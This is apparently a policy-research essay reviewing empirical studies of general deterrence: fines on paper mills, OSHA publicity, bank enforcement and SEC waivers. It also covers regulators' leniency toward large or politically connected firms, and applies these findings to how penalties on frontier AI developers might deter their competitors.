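The probability of a violation across the state was about 64% lower in the year after a fine and about 27% lower in the second year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A study of only the fined mill would therefore have missed most of the reduction in violations.

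These percentages apply to a small number of violations. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills broke a limit. The average regulator in the sample oversaw about nine mills, so it would see roughly two violations a year. At the estimated rates, one fine would prevent about two violations over two years.

Shimshack and Ward compared each state with itself over time, allowing for national trends, the season, paper prices and the state's paper output. Neither unusually careful mills in one state nor a national fall in demand for paper could therefore explain the result. Violations also probably didn't fall just because regulators had imposed fines during bad spells that were about to end anyway. A bad spell at a mill usually ended within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average.

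The study's method can't rule out the possibility that a state agency became stricter in general, publicly fining one mill while privately pressing the others. Only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any of these fines, so a few such cases could have inflated the estimate.

The regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices without fines, and these had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on the other mills.

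Whether a firm was fined mattered more than the size of the fine. Raising a fine by 1% reduced violations by only 0.11%, so doubling it would reduce them by roughly 7%. Licence withdrawal can cost a firm thousands of times as much as these fines did, but its effect on other firms is unlikely to be proportionally larger.

Regulators may get the strongest response when they act after a long period without enforcement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage* (2020) describes a study of earnings announcements by large American companies between 1995 and 2015. Leaks by insiders fell immediately after the Securities and Exchange Commission took enforcement action, and the effect was more significant if the commission had been inactive for a long time. Insiders presumably learned more from an action they did not expect. The order against Anthropic was the first of its kind,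 so other developers should have learned more from it than they will from the next one.

### Publicity about workplace-safety penalties

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about penalties of $40,000 or more. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* used the $40,000 threshold to estimate how the publicity affected other employers.

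A factory fined $41,000 has probably not behaved much worse than one fined $39,000, but nearby firms are more likely to read about its fine. A local recession would affect the firms near both factories alike. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson said that the cutoff in fine size made some press releases "as good as" randomly assigned. Sites just above and just below the cutoff also had similar inspection and violation records, and similar numbers had a union.

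OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at sites in the same industry within 5 kilometres of a facility just over the line. To estimate the effect of one press release, Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24, the increase in the chance of a press release, and got about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, compared with a usual 2.3.

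The next table gives the same calculation for wider areas, each of which includes the smaller ones.

| Distance from the publicised site | Usual violations per inspection | Reduction after a press release | Percentage reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

The true reduction at the nearest sites could plausibly be anything from a fifth of violations to nearly all of them. The effect did not clearly fade over three years, whereas the effect of fines on paper mills had more than halved by the second year. Some employers may have made lasting changes, such as buying safer machines, or later press releases in the same area may have reminded them.

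Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson told Safety+Health for its article *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that this figure rests on several assumptions, including about 311 inspections of other sites in the same industry within 31 miles. An earlier draft by Johnson conservatively estimated 40 or more. There is good evidence that publicity improved compliance, but the number of inspections needed to match one press release is much less certain.

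Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction more than OSHA's. Within 10 kilometres of the workplace it named, a press release reduced violations by about 1.8 per inspection in counties where unions were common and had no measurable effect where they were rare. A union can use the news to demand changes or threaten a strike. AI developers have few unions, but their engineers may have some of the same power because they can often move to a competitor.

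After OSHA issued a press release about a neighbour's violations, employers committed fewer violations of the standards it mentioned, and their violations of other standards fell by the same number. Frightened employers could correct more than OSHA had demanded of their neighbour because OSHA's standards are written down.

Facilities on either side of the $40,000 line paid nearly the same fine, so Johnson measured the added effect of publicity rather than the effect of the penalty itself. An AI regulator would gain little from publicizing the withdrawal of a leading model, since it would be world news within hours anyway.

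### Enforcement against banks

When a regulator orders a bank to stop taking dangerous risks, nearby banks may become more careful because the order frightened them or because the local economy is in trouble. *Regulatory Supervision through Deterrence* (Gopalan, Hann and Mazur, 2020) uses the division of American banks among three federal regulators to separate these explanations. A local slump should affect all neighbouring banks, but news that one regulator has become stricter should matter mainly to the banks it supervises.

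The researchers compared banks under the punished bank's regulator with banks under the other two regulators, before the order and for three years after it. The deterrent effect appeared among banks with the same regulator, which suggests that they were responding to the threat of supervision and not only to local conditions. The effect was stronger when the researchers excluded the crisis years of 2008 to 2013. They note that banks could raise capital more easily outside the crisis. A threat may therefore work better when firms can afford to comply.

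An order can prevent a troubled bank from competing for customers. The thesis *Essays on Banking* found that competition declined after such orders and that rival banks became more stable as a result. Rivals could therefore look safer without having become more careful, a problem that AI regulators would share. The comparison by Gopalan and colleagues would remove this effect if rivals under every regulator gained equally, but the effect would remain if a bank's closest competitors tended to have the same regulator.

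The size of the effect is clearer in lawsuits over racial discrimination in mortgage lending. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, collected the American cases from 1991 to 2023. Before they were sued, the lenders rejected Black applicants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than their competitors did. After settling, they reduced that rate by nearly 4 points, and the change lasted at least four years. Other lenders in the same urban area reduced their rate by 1 point.

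The competing lenders changed about a quarter as much as the lenders that were sued, a much weaker response than among the paper mills. These competitors had already been rejecting fewer Black applicants, so they may have had less to correct. Maury and colleagues describe their evidence as "consistent with" a spillover. This caution is appropriate because a local campaign against discrimination could have led to the lawsuit and also persuaded other lenders to change.

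Penalties can also make other firms more cautious in ways a regulator did not intend. Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues (2018), in *The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking*, found that after a penalty over bad lending, unpunished banks got rid of problem loans and lent less. The effect was stronger in banks that more closely resembled the punished one. Some of the loans they stopped making were probably bad, but sound businesses may also have lost credit.

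Investors also expect similar firms to be penalised. *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (Agarwal and Muckley, 2022) found that British enforcement actions lowered the share prices of both the punished firms and comparable ones. A lower share price may worry managers, particularly before a stock-market listing, but it doesn't show whether they changed their firms' practices.

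### When the penalty is a lost licence

There is far less evidence on suspended or revoked licences, and the best-known case is mainly evidence of how customers responded. ChuoAoyama, a Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, was one of the country's four largest audit firms. Its accountants had approved false accounts at Kanebo, a cosmetics company. In May 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered the firm to suspend most of its auditing for two months, starting in July.

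In *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012), Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension, and that larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. Investors rarely sued auditors in Japan, so Skinner and Srinivasan concluded that clients left because the firm had lost its reputation for good work, not because they expected it to run out of money to pay damages. The firm renamed itself Misuzu, became involved in another client's accounting scandal and closed in 2007.

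ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension was therefore much more severe than its length suggests. A paper mill could keep its customers after a fine, but ChuoAoyama's clients had to consider whether their own investors would trust accounts it had signed. Customers of an AI model might also leave after a short withdrawal, though they would worry more about whether the service would stay available.

No published study appears to have measured whether the suspension made Japan's other large audit firms more careful. They had a reason to be, but they also gained clients. The paper mills' competitors presumably gained little from a $48,000 fine, so fear of punishment better explains their response. Licence withdrawal also brings competitors new customers, so its effect can't be estimated simply by scaling up the results from the mills.

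The suspension of ChuoAoyama did not prevent a failure at another large Japanese firm nine years later. In December 2015 the same agency fined Ernst & Young ShinNihon 2.1 billion yen over its audits of Toshiba and barred it from taking new clients for three months. The suspension may still have deterred some careless auditing, since careful audits are rarely reported in the news.

### What managers say

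For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan asked 233 American firms about environmental penalties against other companies. They chose a severe penalty in each industry, the "signal case", and tested whether managers knew about it. Only 42% could identify it, although 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm. Sixty-three percent said they had done something in response to such cases.

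Most of the firms already obeyed the law for other reasons, so Thornton and her co-authors did not interpret that 63% as strong support for general deterrence. In their view, news of a penalty reminded firms to check that their precautions still worked, and reassured them that they were not foolish to spend money on compliance while a competitor cheated. A selective penalty could weaken that reassurance, because a firm that pays for safeguards would see that a favoured competitor does not have to.

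The same researchers interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants for *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005). Years of steady inspection and enforcement mattered far more to these managers than any single penalty against their own firm or another. Small and medium-sized firms worried about penalties much more than large ones did. Many of the large chemical companies did more than the law required to protect their reputation and keep the public's acceptance.

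Frontier developers resemble those chemical companies in size and concern for reputation, which suggests that a penalty against a competitor would not be their main reason for taking precautions. But they have had little of the steady supervision that the managers considered most important, and a few dramatic orders are a poor substitute for it.

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested whether the threat of punishment made nursing homes obey the rules. They asked the chief executives of 410 Australian homes how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and how much a punishment would hurt, then compared the answers with inspectors' ratings of the homes. They found little sign of simple deterrence, in which homes whose executives expected more punishment would obey more of the rules. The perceived chance of detection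 by the government had some effect, but the perceived severity of the punishment did not.

Makkai and Braithwaite asked nursing home executives about their own risks, not about penalties against other homes. The results are still relevant to general deterrence, because a penalty against a competitor can deter a firm only by changing what the firm expects to happen to itself. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994) reported that threats tended to work on unemotional executives but could backfire with emotional ones. These effects would partly cancel out across all 410 homes.

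### Why the statistics and the answers disagree

A fine can greatly reduce violations among a state's paper mills even when most managers notice no effect. In an average month, about two in every 100 mills would break a limit. After a fine somewhere in the state, fewer than one in 100 would, a reduction of almost two-thirds. The managers of the other 98 could truthfully say that they had been obeying the limits and still were. Fewer than half of the mills in the study broke a limit even once in nine years.

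Surveys taken at a single point in time can also hide deterrence. Executives who know their nursing homes are breaking the rules have more reason to expect punishment than those who run good homes, so the most fearful executives may run the worst homes even if fear has made each of them improve. Studies that follow the same firms before and after a penalty avoid most of this problem.

Managers also may not know, or want to say, why their firm changed. An executive may prefer to credit good values instead of fear, or may have followed a lawyer's advice without hearing which case prompted it. The latter probably happened when accountants passed on news of tax visits to their other clients. According to Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine. This account is third-hand, but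 clients may be franker with their lawyers than with a researcher.

The statistical studies and the surveys disagree more about why firms acted as they did than about what they did. A fine on a nearby mill might frighten a manager or just remind them to repair a filter, and either could lower violations. Formal notices without a fine should also have reminded managers, yet they had no detectable effect on the mills. This is some evidence for fear, though the notices may have attracted too little attention to remind anyone outside the mill that received them.

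Why firms respond to another firm's punishment matters to a regulator mainly when it is deciding how harsh a penalty has to be. If the punishment works mainly as a reminder, a modest, widely publicised fine would achieve much of what a licence withdrawal does, without cutting off any customers. If it works mainly through fear, the regulator needs a penalty that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would notice.

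### Asking AI developers

No survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI developers how they responded to a penalty against a competitor. Researchers could easily adapt Thornton's questions to ask safety managers at OpenAI, Google and Meta whether they can say what was wrong with Fable 5, and what they checked or changed as a result. Answers to the first question would test whether the government had communicated any standard.

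Honest answers might be hard to get from AI developers. A researcher can promise anonymity to 233 firms, but there are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so readers could probably guess which one had admitted to weak safeguards. Companies preparing to sell shares would have their lawyers review anything they said about government pressure.

Statistical studies also have few cases to examine, with only one export order and a few American competitors. New reporting rules in California, New York and Europe will eventually produce figures that researchers can compare over time. Researchers could use the banking study's method to compare developers whose regulator has acted against a firm with developers under a different regulator, although large developers often answer to several regulators at once.

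A fall in reported incidents after a penalty might mean that other developers had become safer or that they had become afraid to report, so interpreting it would require a way to check the reports. Shimshack and Ward could test the mills' honesty by checking whether they reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. AI regulators have no comparable programme of regular visits.

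## Statistical studies of which firms regulators spare

A penalty against one firm deters a competitor less if the competitor expects regulators to spare it. Large firms, firms that others depend on and firms with political allies may expect to be spared. Economists and lawyers have tested whether regulators do spare such firms, mostly using records of American securities cases and of bank closures, which cover far more decisions than the few orders against AI developers.

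### Waivers for large financial firms

Companies that commit serious violations of American securities law automatically lose some of their fundraising privileges. A large, widely followed company normally counts as a "well-known seasoned issuer" and can sell new shares or bonds to the public without waiting for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the offer. A violator can lose that status, and separate "bad actor" rules can stop it from selling securities privately with little disclosure. It can still raise money, but more slowly or with more paperwork, so this disqualification is a mild form of licence withdrawal.

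The SEC can waive disqualification for good cause. *Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja* (2019), a Georgetown law professor's testimony to Congress, summarises the study behind the main figures on who gets a waiver. Between July 2003 and December 2014, almost 82% of waivers went to large financial firms, meaning subsidiaries of public companies with more than 1,000 employees. These firms made up less than 4% of the defendants in SEC cases.

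Large financial firms received waivers at roughly a hundred times the rate of other defendants. This comparison exaggerates any favouritism, because many of the others, such as two-person investment advisers, never had the big-company status that a waiver would have let them keep.

A later count avoids part of this problem by including only settlements that triggered disqualification. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) reports that Velikonja found 762 such settlements among 1,620 over ten years. The SEC granted waivers in 197, or 26%, and most went to big banks and brokers. The other 565 mainly involved individuals and small firms. JPMorgan Chase settled seven such cases and received a waiver every time.

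Knight (2015), in *Why We Need the SEC's 'Bad Actor' Waivers*, objected that nobody knew how many firms had asked for a waiver. If large firms made 82% of the requests, we would expect them to get 82% of the waivers. The SEC publishes only the waivers it grants, so Velikonja could not check this directly. But she found that financial firms owned by public companies almost always received a waiver when disqualified, so few of them can have been refused. Small firms may have asked less often because they expected a refusal or couldn't afford the lawyers, which would also be an advantage of size.

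### The case for waivers

Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair at the time, defended waivers, arguing that the disqualification rules were "intentionally broad" and needed adjusting to each case. Knight quotes her as saying that the agency had approved only about half of the requests for two types of bad-actor waiver in the previous 18 months.

An offence may also be unrelated to the privilege at stake. In 2014 the SEC let the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) keep its status as a well-known seasoned issuer after a criminal conviction for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Commissioner Daniel Gallagher argued that the crime did not make the bank's own financial reports less reliable. If he was right, disqualifying the bank would have punished it further without protecting anyone who bought its shares.

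Disqualification can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a private-equity firm loses access to private sales, so does any company in which it owns 20% of the stock. Velikonja agrees that a waiver makes sense in that case, but she thinks large firms use the same argument to protect themselves. The brokerage Jefferies, for example, warned of harm to its current and potential clients. She describes the harm as lost future business for Jefferies, whose competitors could have served the same clients.

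In 2009 Bank of America told the SEC that it could not operate without a waiver and refused to settle until it was sure of getting one. The SEC gave in. But when the bank lost its status as a well-known seasoned issuer in 2014, Velikonja observed no harm. Citigroup lost the same status in 2010 and again in 2014 and "performed just fine". Both banks received only the milder penalty, though. Bank of America kept its access to private markets, so its experience is not evidence of what the harsher penalty of losing that access would have done.

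Velikonja concludes that the SEC spares large firms because they would otherwise refuse to settle. This is plausible, since a bank can afford years of litigation and a small adviser usually can't. The SEC formally agreed in 2019 to consider settlement offers and waiver requests together. It later stopped but has since resumed the practice, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. SIFMA, Wall Street's trade association, still complained in *Reforming the SEC’s Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets* (2025) that the process was "opaque, and unpredictable".

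### Kara Stein's dissents

The strongest opposition inside the SEC came from Kara Stein, a Democratic commissioner. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kara Stein Takes On Mary Jo White* quotes her fear that the RBS waiver had created a policy "that some firms are just too big to bar". She counted 30 waivers that let companies keep their status as well-known seasoned issuers, 29 of which had gone to large financial institutions and brokers. The figure is weaker evidence about size than she implied, because small companies don't have that status. Large manufacturers and retailers do, so it does suggest that finance was a special case, though banks may simply break securities laws more often because they trade securities constantly.

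In May 2015 five banks pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets or interest rates, and the SEC let all five keep their status. Stein objected mainly to "the recidivism of these institutions", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

Repeated offences are weaker evidence of a bad firm when the firm is huge. The median American advisory firm has ten registered advisers and the largest has more than 30,000. If each adviser had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious case in a given year, the median firm would average one case every thousand years and the largest would average three a year, even if their staff were equally honest. Velikonja acknowledges this, but adds that some large firms are much more likely than others to hire advisers whom competitors have fired. The SEC could therefore compare a firm's offences with its size before deciding how much its record should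 count.

Stein changed the outcome for Bank of America in 2014. White had to stay out of the case because she had once represented the bank's former chief executive, and the other four commissioners split evenly. They ended the deadlock by refusing one waiver and granting the other on condition that a monitor watched the bank's private sales.

### Auditors and large employers

Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that when a client misreported its accounts, the SEC was significantly less likely to name a large audit firm as a defendant than a small one. Officials may have worried about losing another big auditor after Arthur Andersen collapsed. The researchers point out that the difference might also arise because large firms do better audits.

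Employing many people may protect a firm from enforcement, independently of the firm's size. *Government preferences and SEC enforcement* found that large employers were less likely to face SEC action, even after controlling for firm size, the quality of the firm's accounts, distance from an SEC office and political contributions. The paper attributes this to politicians wanting to protect voters' jobs. Frontier AI developers employ few people for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would get less of this protection than a carmaker such as Tesla.

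### Bank closures when other banks are weak

The SEC's criteria can favour a firm that others depend on. Akin Gump's *Implications of SEC’s Revised “WKSI-Waiver” Guidance* explains that officials consider how refusing a waiver would affect the markets, given the company's "significance and its connections to other market participants". These waivers concern modest privileges, so bank closures are a closer comparison for withdrawing an AI developer's main product.

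In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. Brown and Dinç estimated the hazard rate, the chance that a bank fails now, given that it has survived so far. They also had to allow for the 32 banks that other banks bought, because nobody could know whether the government would later have closed them.

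A failing bank was more likely to lose its independence or licence if the country's other banks were strong. The hazard rate was about 15–40% higher where the other banks were well capitalised (at the 75th percentile) than where they were poorly capitalised (at the 25th). A bank with a 10% chance of either outcome when the other banks were weak would therefore have a chance of about 11.5–14% when they were strong. The comparison controls for the bank's own capital and income, and the result held in checks that accounted for financial crises, inflation and economic growth.

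Brown and Dinç found no sign that officials delayed in order to spare other banks losses on loans to the failing one, but their test was weak because the data came from annual accounts and banks often lend to each other overnight. The delay was longer where the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that officials worried about paying for the clean-up. In the terms used for Alder, the cost to the regulator mattered at least as much as the cost to other firms.

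An AI regulator would not have to repay a developer's customers as a government repays bank depositors. But if every frontier developer had the same fault, those customers would have no safer model to switch to. Brown and Dinç ask whether bankers take similar risks because they expect regulators to spare them if they all fail together. AI developers could similarly expect to be spared if they take a shortcut that all their competitors take.

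Officials rarely close a bank. In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took over the bank and kept it running, so the owners lost control but customers kept their accounts. None of the powers that officials have used against AI developers so far would let them take over a developer and keep it running.

### Bank closures before elections

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005), which studies the same banks, finds that governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Voters dislike losing a local bank, and a minister can delay the announcement by a few months until the election is over.

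Liu and Ngo (2014) found something similar in the United States, where banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The reduction was twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature, so rival politicians may make it harder to delay a closure for political reasons.

These two studies deal well with the possibility that spared banks were better run. The date of a governor's election is set years in advance, and a bank has no reason to become more careful as the date approaches. Economic conditions might still improve before an election. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues) mentions evidence that state-owned banks lend more before elections, which could keep a weak private bank's borrowers solvent for a few more months. That explanation fits emerging markets better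 than American states, where governments own very few banks.

### Lobbying and political donations

In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2017) used data on all American commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied. He explains in a summary for the Cato Institute that he counted only severe formal actions, during and after the financial crisis. Each extra year of lobbying experience reduced the chance of such an action by 11.4%. The effect was strongest for national banks that lobbied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that could have revoked HSBC's American charter.

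Political donations seem to have a similar effect in securities cases. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that firms with long-standing political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC had the greatest effect. According to International Business Times, a firm that gave $1 million more over five years through its political action committee, which collects and distributes campaign money, halved its chance of prosecution.

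Politically connected firms may receive more scrutiny, rather than leniency, in the SEC's routine reviews of company filings. Jonas Heese, Mozaffar Khan and Karthik Ramanna found signs of this in research summarised in Alpha Architect's *Do political connections help or hinder SEC oversight?* (2017). Officials could be examining these firms closely and then punishing them lightly, or they could be less biased than the enforcement figures suggest.

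### Whether influential firms behave better

Suppose regulators punish nine in every 100 banks that don't lobby and five in every 100 that do. The lobbying banks may have persuaded officials to overlook their faults. Or they may have fewer faults, because a bank that can afford lobbyists can also afford good compliance staff. They may also be better at hiding their faults. Only the first explanation involves favouritism, and the enforcement figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

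Lambert tried to separate these explanations by looking at how the banks performed afterwards. If banks had lobbied only to show regulators that they were healthy, they should have done better than their peers. Instead, their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets was almost 50% lower. This makes good behaviour an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't exclude concealment. Lambert also concedes that some banks may have lobbied to pass on useful information, and a regulator with few investigators might reasonably start with the banks it knows least about.

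Correia's sample deals better with concealment. It consists of companies that corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, so the SEC could see that something had been wrong with all of them. But some corrections follow fraud and others follow honest mistakes, and honest mistakes may account for more of the corrections by politically connected firms.

Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2018) studied only executives whom the government had already accused of fraud, so none had avoided detection. Those who had made political contributions paid smaller fines, received shorter bans from running public companies and spent less time in prison or on probation. The contributors may, however, have committed milder frauds or hired better lawyers.

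A firm may also start lobbying because it is in trouble. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* reports that about half of SEC investigations involve firms that lobby, more than double the rate of lobbying among firms in general. Such firms would tend to make lobbyists look more heavily punished, so they can't easily explain why Lambert and Correia found the opposite. Lambert and Correia may even have underestimated regulators' leniency towards firms that lobby.

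Together, the studies make a good case that influence gets firms some leniency in American finance, but they are less reliable on how much. The estimates of about half come from industries where firms have dealt with the same agencies for decades, whereas AI developers have had only a few years to build such relationships.

### Three kinds of AI developer

Officials will probably delay penalising a large developer that many others depend on, or impose only part of the penalty. But the developer cannot count on escaping punishment altogether, since even Bank of America lost one privilege and had to accept a monitor to keep another.

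Several modest kinds of leniency could still add up to a weak threat. Alder can spend $40 million on safeguards or risk losing $1 billion if officials withdraw its licence, and officials have an even chance of detecting the fault. If officials who find the fault act 20% of the time, Alder's expected loss is $100 million and it pays for the safeguards. If lobbying helped Alder as much as it helped Lambert's banks, officials would act 11% of the time, and Alder would still pay because its expected loss would be $55 million. If an approaching election reduced the chance by a further 45%, as with American bank failures, the expected loss would fall to $30 million and Alder would go without the safeguards. These percentages come from banking and the effects may overlap, so they only illustrate how leniency accumulates.

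A small developer would probably face the full penalty once officials brought a case, judging by the hundreds of individuals and small firms that never received an SEC waiver. It can't argue that many people depend on it, or hold out for better terms. But the SEC figures cover only offenders the agency pursued, not small ones it never noticed. American officials restricted only the most capable AI models in 2026, so a small developer may avoid restrictions until its models are capable enough to attract attention.

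The evidence is thinnest for a large developer in conflict with the government. Lambert, Correia, and Fulmer and colleagues compared firms or people that had influence with those that did not, and a firm that officials dislike belongs to neither group. Their results can show how much such a firm's risk would rise if it lost its influence. If lobbying reduces the chance of severe action by 44.7%, a bank whose lobbying stopped working would face about 1.8 times its previous risk, the same as a bank that had never lobbied. These comparisons can't measure any further increase imposed as punishment for opposition. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk may be an example of such punishment, but it is a single case on which two courts have disagreed.

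Liu and Ngo's result gives such a developer some reason to worry about one-party government. If having few political rivals helps officials delay action against a bank they want to protect, it may also help them act against a company they want to punish.

Having many dependents would not protect this developer much if officials could exempt them separately, as Commerce did for some users of Mythos 5.
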